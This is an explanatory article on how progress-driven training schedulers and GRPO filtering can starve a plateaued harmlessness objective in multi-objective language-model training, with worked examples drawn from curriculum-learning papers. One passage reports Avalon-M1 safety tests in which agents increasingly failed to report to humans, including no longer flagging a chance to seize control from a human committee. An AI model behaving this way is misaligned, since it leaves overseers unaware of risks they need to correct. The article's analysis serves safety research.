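# Progress-driven training schedules and safety objectives that have stopped improving

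## Training one model on several objectives, and what a plateau means

A progress-driven training schedule shifts a model's training, as it runs, towards whatever the model is currently getting better at. Researchers have proposed several such schedules for large language models. One model now has to learn mathematics, programming, tool use and safe conduct, often in a single run, and time spent on a skill that has stopped improving looks wasted. But a model that already refuses nearly every dangerous request has little room to improve on safety, so its safety score stays flat and the schedule may take training away from safety. The evidence is mixed on whether the model then becomes less safe.

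### Objectives, rewards and emphasis

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Post-training then makes the model practical for people to use. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and continues with reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and a program or a second model scores them. The score is called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

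An objective, as the word is used here, is one thing the model should do well, with its own prompts and its own reward. In mathematics a program can compare the final answer with a known solution, an arrangement that goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For harmlessness, meaning that the model does not give harmful help, the reward usually comes from a classifier that reads the response to a harmful request. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026), a paper on training across several domains, writes the combined problem as

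$$\max_{\theta} \; \sum_{d=1}^{D} \alpha_d \, \mathbb{E}\big[R_d(p, y)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $R_d(p,y)$ is the reward that objective $d$ assigns to response $y$ on prompt $p$, and $\alpha_d$ is the fraction of prompts that come from objective $d$. A scheduler is a rule that changes the $\alpha$'s, or some equivalent weight, during training.

One example will run through everything that follows. A model trains on mathematics, code and harmlessness, with a third of the prompts each. It solves 40% of the mathematics problems and 50% of the coding problems, and both figures are rising. On harmful requests, 98% of its responses are safe, and that figure has not moved for some time. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

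Developers report losses from approaches similar to training the three objectives one after another. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes gains in one domain eroding performance in domains the model had trained on earlier. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean-English model, reports that reinforcement learning on a single capability often taught the model to exploit that capability's reward while it got worse at behaviours missing from that stage. In a direct comparison in *Olmo 3* (2025), training on one domain lowered scores outside it, while training on a mixture steadily improved them. Most developers therefore mix objectives, and have to decide how much of each to include.

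A training schedule can change the emphasis on an objective through its sampling share, which is the fraction of prompts drawn from it, or through a weight on its loss or reward, which makes each of its prompts count for more or less. Halving either one halves the objective's average contribution to the gradient, but halving the share also means that contribution comes from a smaller and noisier sample of prompts. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) compared the two methods in pretraining and found that changing loss weights on a fixed stream of data reached a broader range of trade-offs between a knowledge test and a mathematics test than changing the data mixture did.

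The size of the gradient matters too, and nobody sets it directly. (The gradient is the direction and size of the change that a batch of examples makes to the parameters.) Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, a method for dividing training among tasks, write the gradient of a mixed batch as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_i p_i \, g_i(\theta)$$

with $p_i$ the sampling share of task $i$ and $g_i$ the average gradient from its prompts. If $g_i$ is close to zero, a large $p_i$ buys very little. Harmlessness could hold a third of the prompts in the running example and still supply far less than a third of the change to the model. Its effective share, the fraction of prompts that come from it and actually change the model, would then sit well below its sampling share.

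### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

The size of $g_i$ depends on the learning algorithm. Many of the systems discussed here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works as follows. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, often 16. The reward function scores each of them. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every response, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

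$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward of response $j$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model gives 16 responses to a harmful request, of which 15 are safe (reward 1) and one is unsafe (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.94 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so each safe response gets an advantage of about +0.26 and the unsafe one gets about −3.9. With eight safe and eight unsafe responses, the advantages would be +1 and −1. A rare failure therefore leads to a strong correction when it appears in the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation,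 which enlarges advantages on prompts the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If all 16 responses are safe, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

GRPO often also includes a penalty for moving the model too far from a reference copy. This penalty could in principle preserve a behaviour that is not being trained. But *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies it to prompts in the training data, so it does not directly protect the model's behaviour on harmful requests that the scheduler no longer samples. Some developers also omit the penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, sets its coefficient to zero.

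### Three reasons for a flat score

A plateau is a stretch of training in which an objective's measured score stays roughly flat. How a scheduler should respond depends on the cause, which cannot be identified from the flat score alone.

A plateau may mean that the behaviour is close to its maximum. Performance on individual prompts can reach this point quickly. In a pilot experiment in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two models that reason about images and text, the model passed 90% accuracy on more than half of all prompts after 200 training steps. If harmlessness at 98% is a plateau of this kind, cutting its share of training is reasonable because more training would add little. The share should still be high enough to maintain the behaviour, and that level can only be found by experiment.

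A plateau may also mean that learning is stuck well below the maximum. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on several kinds of task, notes that uniform sampling uses much of its budget on problems the model cannot yet solve, where every response in a group can score zero. The reward curve is then flat because there is no success to reinforce. Yu and colleagues point out that such a task may become learnable later, once the model has gained the abilities the task depends on. A scheduler should then change the prompts, or drop the task for a while and return to it later. Changing the prompts can be enough. In *GLM-4.5* (2025), accuracy on a mathematics competition levelled off in a run that stayed on moderately difficult problems, and the developers' remedy was to switch to a harder set in a second stage.

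The remaining possibility is that the metric has hit its ceiling but the behaviour can still improve. *BenchEvolver* (2026) trained a model on a set of seed problems and, separately, on harder problems evolved from them. Reward started high and soon saturated on the seeds, but started low and kept rising on the harder versions. For harmlessness, the equivalent would be a model that is safe on 98% of bluntly worded requests but much less reliable on disguised ones. Changing harmlessness's share of training would not fix that. The developer needs harder prompts or a better grader, after which the objective would show progress again.

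A model's ability can even fall while its reward stays flat. In one of the GLM vision experiments, the graders for two groups of image questions were easy to fool. After step 150, the reward on science and mathematics, which had a carefully tuned grader, stopped growing, while scores on benchmarks for the same subjects dropped sharply. A scheduler that used only the reward would have recorded a plateau rather than a decline.

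Rules that look at recent improvement give all of these the same value. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) offers a compact case, a score for choosing training tasks after a short trial run:

$$s = (1 - \bar{r}) \cdot \max(0, \Delta)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the early average reward and $\Delta$ is how much the reward rose. A harmlessness task at 0.98 with no gain scores zero. So does a coding task stuck at 0.10. And if harmlessness does creep up by one point, its score is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, against 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 for a mathematics task at 0.40 that gained five points, a difference of 150 times. Using the GRPO loss in place of the reward would not help, because, as Ramesh and colleagues show, it can take the value zero both when every response is wrong and when every response is right. They use the reward itself to tell failing tasks from mastered ones.

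### The hypothesis as a chain of four claims

The fear that progress-driven scheduling endangers safety is really a conjunction:

1. The scheduler cuts the share of an objective whose score is flat.
2. The behaviour drifts once it gets little or no training.
3. The developers do not see the drift in time.
4. The scheduler does not restore the objective's share.

All four have to hold before a flat harmlessness score turns into a less safe model, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

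Whether a flat domain's share of training falls depends on the scheduling rule. *Nash-MOPD* (2026) criticises one scheduler, D³-MOPD, because favouring large recent gains may undersample domains that improve slowly. The cut need not be drastic. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) adapts the same scheduler to five domains and guarantees each one 10% before adding a part that depends on progress. Under that formula, when at least one other domain is improving, a completely flat domain gets between about 11.6% and 14.4%, apart from small random variation, compared with 20% under an equal split.

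Whether the drift occurs is an empirical question. It is plausible, because *Olmo 3* and the A.X K2 report both describe behaviours outside the training mixture getting worse. But the *Olmo 3* comparison concerns instruction following and general chat quality, and harmlessness may not behave the same way.

Noticing the drift and restoring the share depend on each other more than the list suggests. A scheduler commonly reads an objective's score from the training prompts it has just sampled, so the less it samples harmlessness, the less data it has on harmlessness. Yu and colleagues warn that task averages from a single batch are noisy and that some tasks may get only a few samples. When the scheduler does detect a decline, its response depends on how it defines learning progress. If progress is signed, a falling score counts as negative and may push the share down further. If progress is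 absolute, a fall counts the same as a gain and brings back training on that objective.

### How common adaptive mixtures are

The chain matters in practice only as far as developers use such schedulers. Yu and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the reports on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Tulu 3 all describe reinforcement learning over mixtures of tasks but do not focus on adapting the mixture as the model changes.

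Other reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit that description. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports a mix of about 55% multiple-choice questions, 30% tool calling and 15% structured output for one stage. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) keeps the ratio between domains fixed in every batch and adapts only the difficulty of the problems. The GLM vision models similarly use domain proportions set in advance from pilot runs and continuously re-weight difficulty levels. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is closest to the running example because a single stage of reinforcement learning covers mathematics, code and safety, among other things. It takes its approach to mixture and difficulty from earlier NVIDIA work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) avoids much of the problem by training a separate expert for each domain and then distilling the experts into one model.

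Developers who change the proportions often do so between stages. MiniMax raised the share of agent and coding tasks as training went on. The A.X K2 team looked for the weakest behaviours at intermediate checkpoints, re-weighted the data to address them, and added safety to the mixture in later stages. This re-weighting is close to the opposite of rewarding progress, because a weak behaviour gets more training whether or not it is improving. An "adaptive" sampler may also keep the proportions constant. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses one to hold a fixed target mixture, which would otherwise shift towards domains whose responses finish sooner.

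Small gains may partly explain the slow uptake. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compared three adaptive mixtures of mathematics, logic and science with a fixed equal mixture, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 12 matched random seeds. The fixed mixture averaged 49.00, and the adaptive ones averaged between 49.16 and 49.61. Every confidence interval for the difference included zero.

At least one later laboratory report, *Avalon-M1*, describes a progress-driven mixture. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents across 147 environments, which they sampled by absolute learning progress. Each environment's probability is proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$, where $Q$ is the size of the smoothed recent change in its reward and $\tau$ is 0.1. An environment with $Q = 0.2$ is therefore sampled about seven times as often as one whose reward is flat.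 In training, environments that saturated were sampled less.

In Zarov and colleagues' safety tests, agents nearly always refused harmful actions throughout training, but they reported problems to humans less consistently. In one scenario, at least 99% of agents declined to sign a doctored safety report at every checkpoint. In a scenario where agents could seize control from a human committee, every run at step 50 filed a concern with an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards at most 7% did. The share of runs with a report fell from 77% to zero in a cyberattack scenario, and fell and then largely recovered in the whistleblowing scenario. Anyone tracking only refusal would have seen a plateau near the maximum and missed these changes. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, though their experiments do not isolate the cause. The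 decline is weak evidence against the sampler, because these scenarios were not part of training and the sampler could not have reduced their share of it.

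## Curricula that follow learning progress

Sampling by learning progress, as in *Avalon-M1*, predates large language models. It comes from research on artificial curiosity, in which researchers wanted a machine to choose its own training examples. Their solution was to have it practise wherever its performance was improving fastest. A learner that follows this rule moves on from whatever it has mastered, and the early papers describe this as an advantage.

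### Curiosity as progress in prediction

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an agent with a controller that chooses actions and a world model that predicts their results. An earlier design rewarded the controller whenever the predictions were wrong, so that it would seek out what the world model could not yet predict. That design fails in a world with random parts, because predictions there stay wrong and the controller keeps getting rewarded. The 1991 design rewards changes in the reliability of the predictions. The controller then gets no reward for random parts of the world, where the predictions cannot improve, or for parts the world model already predicts well. Schmidhuber intended both effects and wanted little further training time to go to parts of the world that are "already well-modelled". In a simulated world of 100 states with partly random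 reactions, the error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, put the idea into a physical robot on a baby's play mat. They define learning progress as the fall in mean prediction error,

$$LP(t) = \bar{e}(t-\tau) - \bar{e}(t)$$

where $\bar{e}$ averages the errors over a recent stretch of experience and $\tau$ is typically 15 steps. The robot first spent its time in situations that were easy to learn, then shifted to harder ones. An activity it had learned gave no more progress and so stopped attracting it.

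Two of their design choices matter for later work. The robot kept a separate record of errors for each kind of activity. Without separate records, the error would drop whenever the robot switched from a hard activity to an easy one, and the drop would look like progress. Later schedulers that follow scores keep one record per task for the same reason. Oudeyer and colleagues also gave the robot a separate learner for each kind of activity, to avoid the forgetting typical of a single learner. The robot therefore lost very little by leaving a mastered activity, because practice elsewhere did not alter what it had learned there.

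A language model lacks that protection because it has one set of parameters for all its objectives. In *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a single network learned to cross a small grid world with obstacles 80% of the time. It then trained on an empty grid until its success on the obstacle grid fell to 10% or less, and then returned to the obstacle grid. It forgot and relearned the crossing every time this cycle was repeated. In some runs forgetting took longer with each repetition, and in others the cycle stayed regular. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that language models also forget prompts they had learned, though less so when training replays them.

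The theoretical case for learning progress is limited. According to *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, learning progress began as a pragmatic device, researchers later showed it to be optimal under specific assumptions, and it still has no agreed formula. The choice of formula determines what happens to an objective that has stopped improving.

### Prediction gain as the reward of a bandit

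Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, treat the choice of task as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide the plays between trying the machines out and using the best one so far. Here each task is a machine, and the payout is how much the network learns from a batch. They tried several measures of this, and the most consistent one for ordinary training was prediction gain:

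$$\nu = L(x, \theta) - L(x, \theta')$$

$L(x,\theta)$ is the loss on batch $x$ before the network trains on it, and $L(x,\theta')$ is the loss afterwards. The algorithm divides the gain by the time the batch takes to process and rescales the result to between −1 and 1. Anything below the 20th percentile of past values becomes −1, and anything above the 80th becomes 1. The bandit algorithm Exp3.S then raises or lowers the task's weight. It also spreads 5% of its choices evenly over all tasks.

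Suppose harmlessness were one of three such tasks. The analogy is loose because Graves and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning. The model already gives the right response with high probability, so the loss is small and a training step hardly changes it. The gain is therefore near the bottom of the recorded range, the reward is close to −1, and the task's weight falls. In the limit, harmlessness gets only its share of the 5%, which is under 2% of batches.

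Prediction gain differs from the slope of a score curve. If the network has partly forgotten a task since the last visit, the loss on a fresh batch is higher and one training step reduces it more, so forgetting should raise the reward. The bandit receives this higher reward only when it draws the task, but Exp3.S divides each reward by the probability of having chosen that task, so a single high reward from a rarely chosen task is weighted heavily.

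Graves and colleagues show that prediction gain is a biased measure of progress. Its expected value equals the true expected progress plus the variance of the gradient, so the rule ranks the noisier of two tasks higher when their progress is equal. A task whose gradients are all tiny scores low on both terms.

On bAbI, a set of 20 simple question-answering tasks, prediction gain clearly beat uniform sampling in speed and in the number of tasks completed. On a sequence-copying problem with 169 levels of difficulty, it was somewhat faster. But Graves and colleagues call uniform sampling "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They guess that, even with equal sampling, the tasks on which the network is improving fastest dominate the gradient. If they are right, a mastered objective already contributes little to the gradient under equal sampling, and a progress-driven scheduler reduces that contribution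 further.

An independent test had mixed results. Collier and Beel (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Syllabuses for Curriculum Learning*, found prediction gain competitive on a plain copying problem. On a version that also requires repetitions, uniform sampling reached near-zero error on the hardest task twice as fast as prediction gain, and four of prediction gain's ten runs failed to converge. Collier and Beel suspect that dividing the reward by input length favoured tasks with many repetitions, which have short inputs but are hard. They also tried training only on the current task and moving on once the network had mastered it. On plain copying, these networks did almost no better than chance across the full range of tasks, because they had forgotten the earlier ones. Spreading 20% of the batches over all tasks brought the error on the full range close to zero.

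### Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, published a similar method at about the same time, and theirs is closer to what language-model schedulers now use. The student is the model in training and the teacher is the scheduler. When the student has trained on task $a$, the teacher takes the change in score since that task's previous turn as its reward $r$, and updates a running estimate of progress:

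$$Q_{t+1}(a) = \alpha r_t + (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(a)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, their setting, the newest change makes up a tenth of the estimate. The teacher then either picks the task with the largest estimate, apart from occasional random choices, or draws a task from a Boltzmann distribution:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{|Q(a)|/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{|Q(i)|/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the teacher favors tasks with higher $|Q|$. Matiisen and colleagues used 0.0004 for their addition experiments, so a difference of 0.001 in $|Q|$ makes one task about 12 times as likely as another. At the temperature of 0.1 used in *Avalon-M1*, the same difference changes the odds by 1%. Two teams can therefore both report Boltzmann sampling by absolute progress even though their schedulers treat a flat objective very differently.

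The formula uses the absolute value of the slope so that tasks the model is forgetting get more practice, whereas a signed rule would give them less. Matiisen and colleagues call using the absolute slope "crucial". When they compared both forms on the addition of nine-digit numbers, the absolute form improved almost every variant of the algorithm, though they tested a small network with three runs per setting. The method also matched a hand-designed curriculum for navigating a maze in Minecraft, but those results leave out some failed runs.

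In their idealised picture, the teacher begins with uniform sampling, moves to whichever task is improving, leaves it when its curve flattens, and returns to uniform sampling once every curve is flat. In principle, then, a mastered task is neglected only temporarily. In the running example, harmlessness would get its third of the prompts back once mathematics and code had both stopped improving. But a run may end before then, because language-model developers have little reason to keep paying for a run in which nothing improves.

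How a decline shows up depends on the variant. In the simple one, meant for reinforcement learning, the teacher gets a task's score only when it trains on that task. If harmlessness goes unvisited for 1,000 steps and loses three points, the next visit records the whole change of −0.03 at once. That is much larger than the gains mathematics makes between visits, so the teacher would switch heavily to harmlessness. Noise in a single score could trigger the same switch. Another variant fits a line through the last ten scores, which spreads the decline over the time that has passed. The three-point drop becomes about 0.00003 per step, and if mathematics gained eight points over the same period, its rate of 0.00008 would still rank higher. The batch version avoids the dependence on visits by testing every task on a held-out validation set after each training step. Matiisen and colleagues recommend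 it mainly for supervised learning, because scoring an episode in reinforcement learning usually takes much more computation.

### The Minecraft study

Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, tested learning progress on a much larger problem at OpenAI. An agent playing Minecraft gets the name of an item and has five minutes to obtain it. The 107 items range from dirt and saplings to diamond tools, and many require others first. For example, the agent needs wooden tools to dig stone and stone tools to dig iron. An item counts as found when the agent obtains it in at least 5% of attempts.

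They chose learning progress over the common alternative of practising tasks with intermediate success, because success can be intermediate on a task even when the agent can't improve further. For example, jungle wood exists only in jungles. If a fifth of episodes start in a jungle, the success rate for obtaining it can never exceed 20%, and further practice is useless once the agent reaches that rate.

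Progress here is the gap between two moving averages of each item's success rate. The fast one, $p_{\text{fast}}$, averages the success rate itself, and the slow one, $p_{\text{slow}}$, applies the same averaging to $p_{\text{fast}}$. The absolute version uses $|p_{\text{fast}} - p_{\text{slow}}|$, and the other version counts only improvements, setting the gap to zero when $p_{\text{fast}}$ is below $p_{\text{slow}}$. The averages have a time scale of 1,250 optimisation steps, in runs of about 50,000 steps.

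| Training scheme | Items found |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 17 |
| Uniform sampling, fixed exploration bonus | 43 |
| Uniform sampling, dynamic exploration bonus | about 70 |
| Learning progress (improvements only), dynamic bonus | 79 |
| Learning progress (absolute), dynamic bonus | 82 |

The contrast of 82 with 17 overstates the curriculum's effect, because both progress-driven schemes also include the exploration bonus. This bonus is an extra reward for obtaining items other than the requested one, and in its dynamic form it covers only items the agent cannot yet obtain reliably. The fair baseline is the 70 items that uniform sampling found with the same bonus. Each scheme also had only one run, because a run took 21 days on 32 GPUs, so the three-item difference between the two progress rules is weak evidence that one is better. Kanitscheider and colleagues say that variation between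 runs was low, and they present the study as "partial work".

The two rules differ much more during training than in their final counts. When only improvements counted as progress, the number of items the agent could obtain collapsed and recovered repeatedly. In Kanitscheider and colleagues' explanation, the agent gets slightly better at a surface item, such as saplings, and the curriculum samples it more. The agent then spends more time on the surface and improves at other surface items, which the curriculum also samples more. Meanwhile it forgets how to obtain underground items, but the curriculum doesn't have it practice them because a falling success rate counts as zero progress. Only 24 of the 107 items are on the surface, so the agent loses most of what it had learned. After 1,000 to 2,000 steps, it starts to improve at some underground item again, the curriculum samples that item more,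 and the agent quickly recovers the rest. The speed of the recovery suggests that much of the skill had remained in the network.

The absolute rule avoided these cycles with only sporadic practice on old items. This is the best evidence in the early literature that a progress-driven scheduler can protect what a model has already learned. It is weak evidence about harmlessness, though, because with a 5% threshold, an item that fell from 98% to 90% would count as perfectly retained.

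The study also contains a feature that works against mastered tasks in both versions. Before taking the gap, Kanitscheider and colleagues pass each average through

$$f(p) = \frac{(1-p_\theta)\,p}{p + p_\theta(1-2p)}, \qquad p_\theta = 0.1$$

This function is steep near zero and almost flat near one, so a small change in success close to 0% counts 81 times as much as the same change close to 100%. They chose it because they want the agent to learn as many items as possible, so going from 0.01% to 5% on a new item matters much more to them than going from 95% to 99.99% on an old one. This makes sense for collecting items, but for harmlessness, going from 95% to 99.99% would cut the number of unsafe responses by a factor of 500, and a developer might care about that more than about anything else in the run.

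The sampling function puts roughly 90% of the weight on the 20% of items with the most progress. The other items get, on average, about an eighth of the weight they would get under uniform sampling. Kanitscheider and colleagues kept sampling them partly because training on only the top items could make the model forget all the others.

### What signed and absolute rules do with a slipping score

The running example shows how much these details matter. Suppose harmlessness has slipped, with a slow average of 0.98 and a fast average of 0.95. The slow and fast averages are 0.40 and 0.48 for mathematics, and 0.50 and 0.54 for code. Subtracting the slow average from the fast one gives gaps of −0.03 for harmlessness, +0.08 for mathematics and +0.04 for code.

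A simple way to turn gaps into shares is to make them proportional. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, did this for a simulated robot arm that learns several skills with one shared network:

$$p_i = \frac{\epsilon}{N} + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

The first term is a random share, which lets the agent check that it is still competent at what it has learned. Without this term, a rule that counts only improvements gives harmlessness nothing, while the absolute rule gives it 0.03 out of 0.15, or 20%. Applying the Minecraft function $f$ first shrinks the harmlessness gap to 0.0036 and the mathematics gap to 0.035, and harmlessness's share drops to 7%.

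The last column of the table below spreads the same three-point loss over 6,250 steps. When a score changes at a steady rate, the gap between the two averages settles at that rate multiplied by the time scale of 1,250 steps, so the harmlessness gap can never exceed 0.006. The mathematics and code figures are unchanged.

| Rule | Harmlessness flat | Gap of 0.03 | Slow slide, gap of 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|
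| Proportional, improvements only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional, absolute | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| Proportional, absolute, extra weight on low success | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| Boltzmann at τ = 0.1, signed | 21% | 17% | 20% |
| Boltzmann at τ = 0.1, absolute | 21% | 27% | 22% |

The signed Boltzmann rule gives a falling objective less practice than a flat one, when it should get more. The absolute rules do give it more, but none of them restores harmlessness to its initial third of the prompts, because they compare its decline with the gains elsewhere, and a three-point loss is a smaller change than an eight-point gain. A slow decline has little effect on the schedule, even though the model ends up just as unsafe. At the temperature of 0.0004 used in the addition experiments, mathematics would get almost all the prompts in both Boltzmann rows, regardless of how harmlessness changed.

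The score on a mastered objective also has less room to change. A mathematics score of 0.40 can rise by 60 points over a run, so a drop of several points in harmlessness looks small in comparison, even though it might multiply the number of unsafe responses. The absolute rule works best against a collapse like the one the Minecraft agent went through.

Measurement makes slow declines harder still. Kanitscheider and colleagues work out the best interval for comparing two noisy success rates. If the interval is too short the difference is mostly noise, and if it is too long it misses recent changes. The optimum is

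$$\Delta t = \left(\frac{8\sigma^2}{n\,\mu''^2}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples in each measurement, $\sigma^2$ their variance, and $\mu''$ the curvature of the true success rate. An objective with a sixteenth of the samples needs an interval twice as long. So if the scheduler measures harmlessness only on the prompts it trains on, cutting the share also slows down the signal that would restore it.

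Colas and colleagues break this link by separating measurement from training. Their agent uses 10% of its episodes to test itself on randomly chosen skills and computes progress from these tests alone, so it still measures skills it doesn't practise. Random selection also guarantees every skill some practice. With three objectives and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a harmlessness objective whose score had stopped improving would still get 3.3% of the prompts. Experiments with robot arms cannot show whether such a small share is enough to maintain safety behaviour, so this would need to be tested directly.

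### The mastering-rate critique

Willems, Lahlou and Bengio (2020), in *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning*, argue that samplers based on learning progress can spend too much time on mastered tasks, rather than neglect them. They trained an agent on three increasingly difficult grid-world tasks, which were opening a locked door, picking up a box behind it, and doing the same with a ball blocking the door. After about 500,000 steps the agent had learned the first two, but a sampler based on absolute progress still spent 90% of the training on them. Small changes in the agent's nearly perfect scores kept the sampler on these tasks, because its score on the third was not changing at all. Early in training, before the agent could do the first task, the same sampler had spent 66% of the time on the two harder ones.

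This does not contradict the fear about harmlessness. A nearly mastered task dominates when no other task is improving, and in the running example mathematics and code are improving. Willems and colleagues also say that the excess practice stops if the learned task reaches a plateau. Progress-driven rules therefore give old skills more practice when learning has stalled than when other skills are improving. The second situation is probably more dangerous for an old skill, since the model is then changing quickly.

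Their remedy is to favour tasks that are learnable but not yet learned. They define the mastering rate of a task as

$$M = \frac{\bar{r} - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the recent average return and the other two terms are running estimates of the lowest and highest possible averages. The developer also supplies an ordering of the tasks. A task then gets attention in proportion to three factors: how well the agent has mastered its prerequisites, how much of the task itself remains to be learned (mixed with absolute progress), and how far the agent is from mastering the tasks that build on it. In two harder sets of grid worlds with ten runs each, this did much better than the progress-based sampler, which in one of them never obtained a positive return on any task.

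The replacement also gives a mastered objective little training. Suppose the three objectives in the running example are treated as unordered, possible scores run from 0 to 1, and the weight on what remains to be learned is 0.6, the paper's setting. Harmlessness then gets about 1% of the training while its score is flat. If the score slips to 0.95 at the pace assumed above, absolute progress raises that share to about 13%, which is still less than the 20% under the plain absolute rule.

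Willems and colleagues can move on from mastered tasks because their harder tasks involve the easier ones. An agent that fetches a box from behind a locked door has to open the door, so practice on the harder task maintains the easier one. They expect that moving on to a harder task will usually improve the earlier one too. Matiisen and colleagues similarly assume that the final task contains elements of all the previous ones. The usual argument for moving on from a mastered task is much weaker for harmlessness, because a model can solve any number of mathematics problems without having to decline a dangerous request.

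## Mastered prompts: zero gradients and filtering in group-based reinforcement learning

Learning-progress curricula reduce training on a mastered objective by sampling it less. Under GRPO, the objective gets less training even when its sampling share stays the same, because a prompt that the model always gets right does not change the model. Many training systems also drop such prompts from the batch, and at least one permanently deletes them from the training data.

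### How an objective fades under a fixed mixture

For one prompt $x$ with $G$ responses, and leaving out the clipping that limits the size of each update, the GRPO gradient is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y_j$, and $A_j$ is the advantage, the response's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$. If all the responses are right, or all are wrong, each reward equals the mean, every $A_j$ is zero, and so is the sum.

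With pass/fail rewards and a success rate of $p$, the probability of such a uniform group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At 98% safe and eight responses per prompt, that comes to 85%, so only about 15% of harmlessness prompts produce a gradient. Of the prompts that the model solves half the time, more than 99% do. Suppose harmlessness has 20% of the prompts and the model succeeds half the time on all the others. The effective share of harmlessness is then

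$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.149}{0.2 \times 0.149 + 0.8 \times 0.992} \approx 3.6\%$$

In the running example, where harmlessness has a third of the prompts, the same calculation gives about 7%.

Uniform groups are common in practice. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. The share of responses in uniform groups rose from about 60% to over 80% during training.

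An average of 98% allows at most 15% of groups to be mixed, and the share is lower when prompts differ in difficulty. If the model is always safe on nine in ten harmful requests and safe 80% of the time on the rest, the average is still 98%, but only 8% of groups are mixed. However, the calculation assumes that the classifier labels each response safe or unsafe. If it gives a graded score instead, eight safe responses will rarely score exactly the same, and dividing by $\sigma$ enlarges even tiny differences. Harmlessness would then keep most of its effective share, though some of the updates might follow noise in the classifier.

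The fading also partly corrects itself. If the model becomes less safe, more groups contain an unsafe response and the effective share rises:

| Safe responses | Groups with no gradient | Effective share, from a 20% sampling share |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 85% | 3.6% |
| 95% | 66% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 43% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 17% | 17.3% |

This correction handles slow declines better than sampling by absolute learning progress, which hardly reacts to them. The effective share depends only on how safe the model is now, so a slow drop to 90% brings back as much training as a sudden one. But the correction doesn't guarantee that safety stays at 98%. The score settles where the corrections balance the drift caused by the other objectives, and a developer can't work out that point from the formula. The correction also works only while harmful requests remain in the training data.

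### What a penalty for leaving the reference model still does

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the full GRPO objective, which subtracts a penalty $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for moving away from the reference model, usually the model as it was at the start of the run. The penalty does not involve the advantage, so it still produces a gradient when every response has earned the same reward. As long as the batch includes harmful requests, the penalty pulls the model's responses to them back towards those of the reference model.

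The penalty helps to preserve refusals if supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model to refuse, because the reference model then refuses too. If the model learned to refuse during the reinforcement learning run itself, the penalty pulls it back towards a less safe starting point.

Experiments on mathematics and code fit this account. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* tested penalties with $\beta$ at 0.001 and 0.01. On code, the starting models could solve more than 80% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. The stronger penalty preserved most of this ability but sharply limited how much the model improved. On mathematics, where the starting models had more left to learn, models forgot more under either penalty than when trained with replay of their earlier correct solutions.

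A filter that discards uniform groups also discards the penalty on them, so a mastered harmful request does not affect the update.

### Dynamic sampling in DAPO

*DAPO* (2025) popularized this kind of filter as dynamic sampling. It draws more prompts than it needs and generates a group of responses to each. It discards groups in which all or none of the responses are correct, and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full. DAPO added the filter because the number of fully solved prompts kept rising during training, which left fewer prompts contributing to each update and made the gradient noisier. With the filter, training reached the same performance in less time. DAPO's objective also has no reference penalty.

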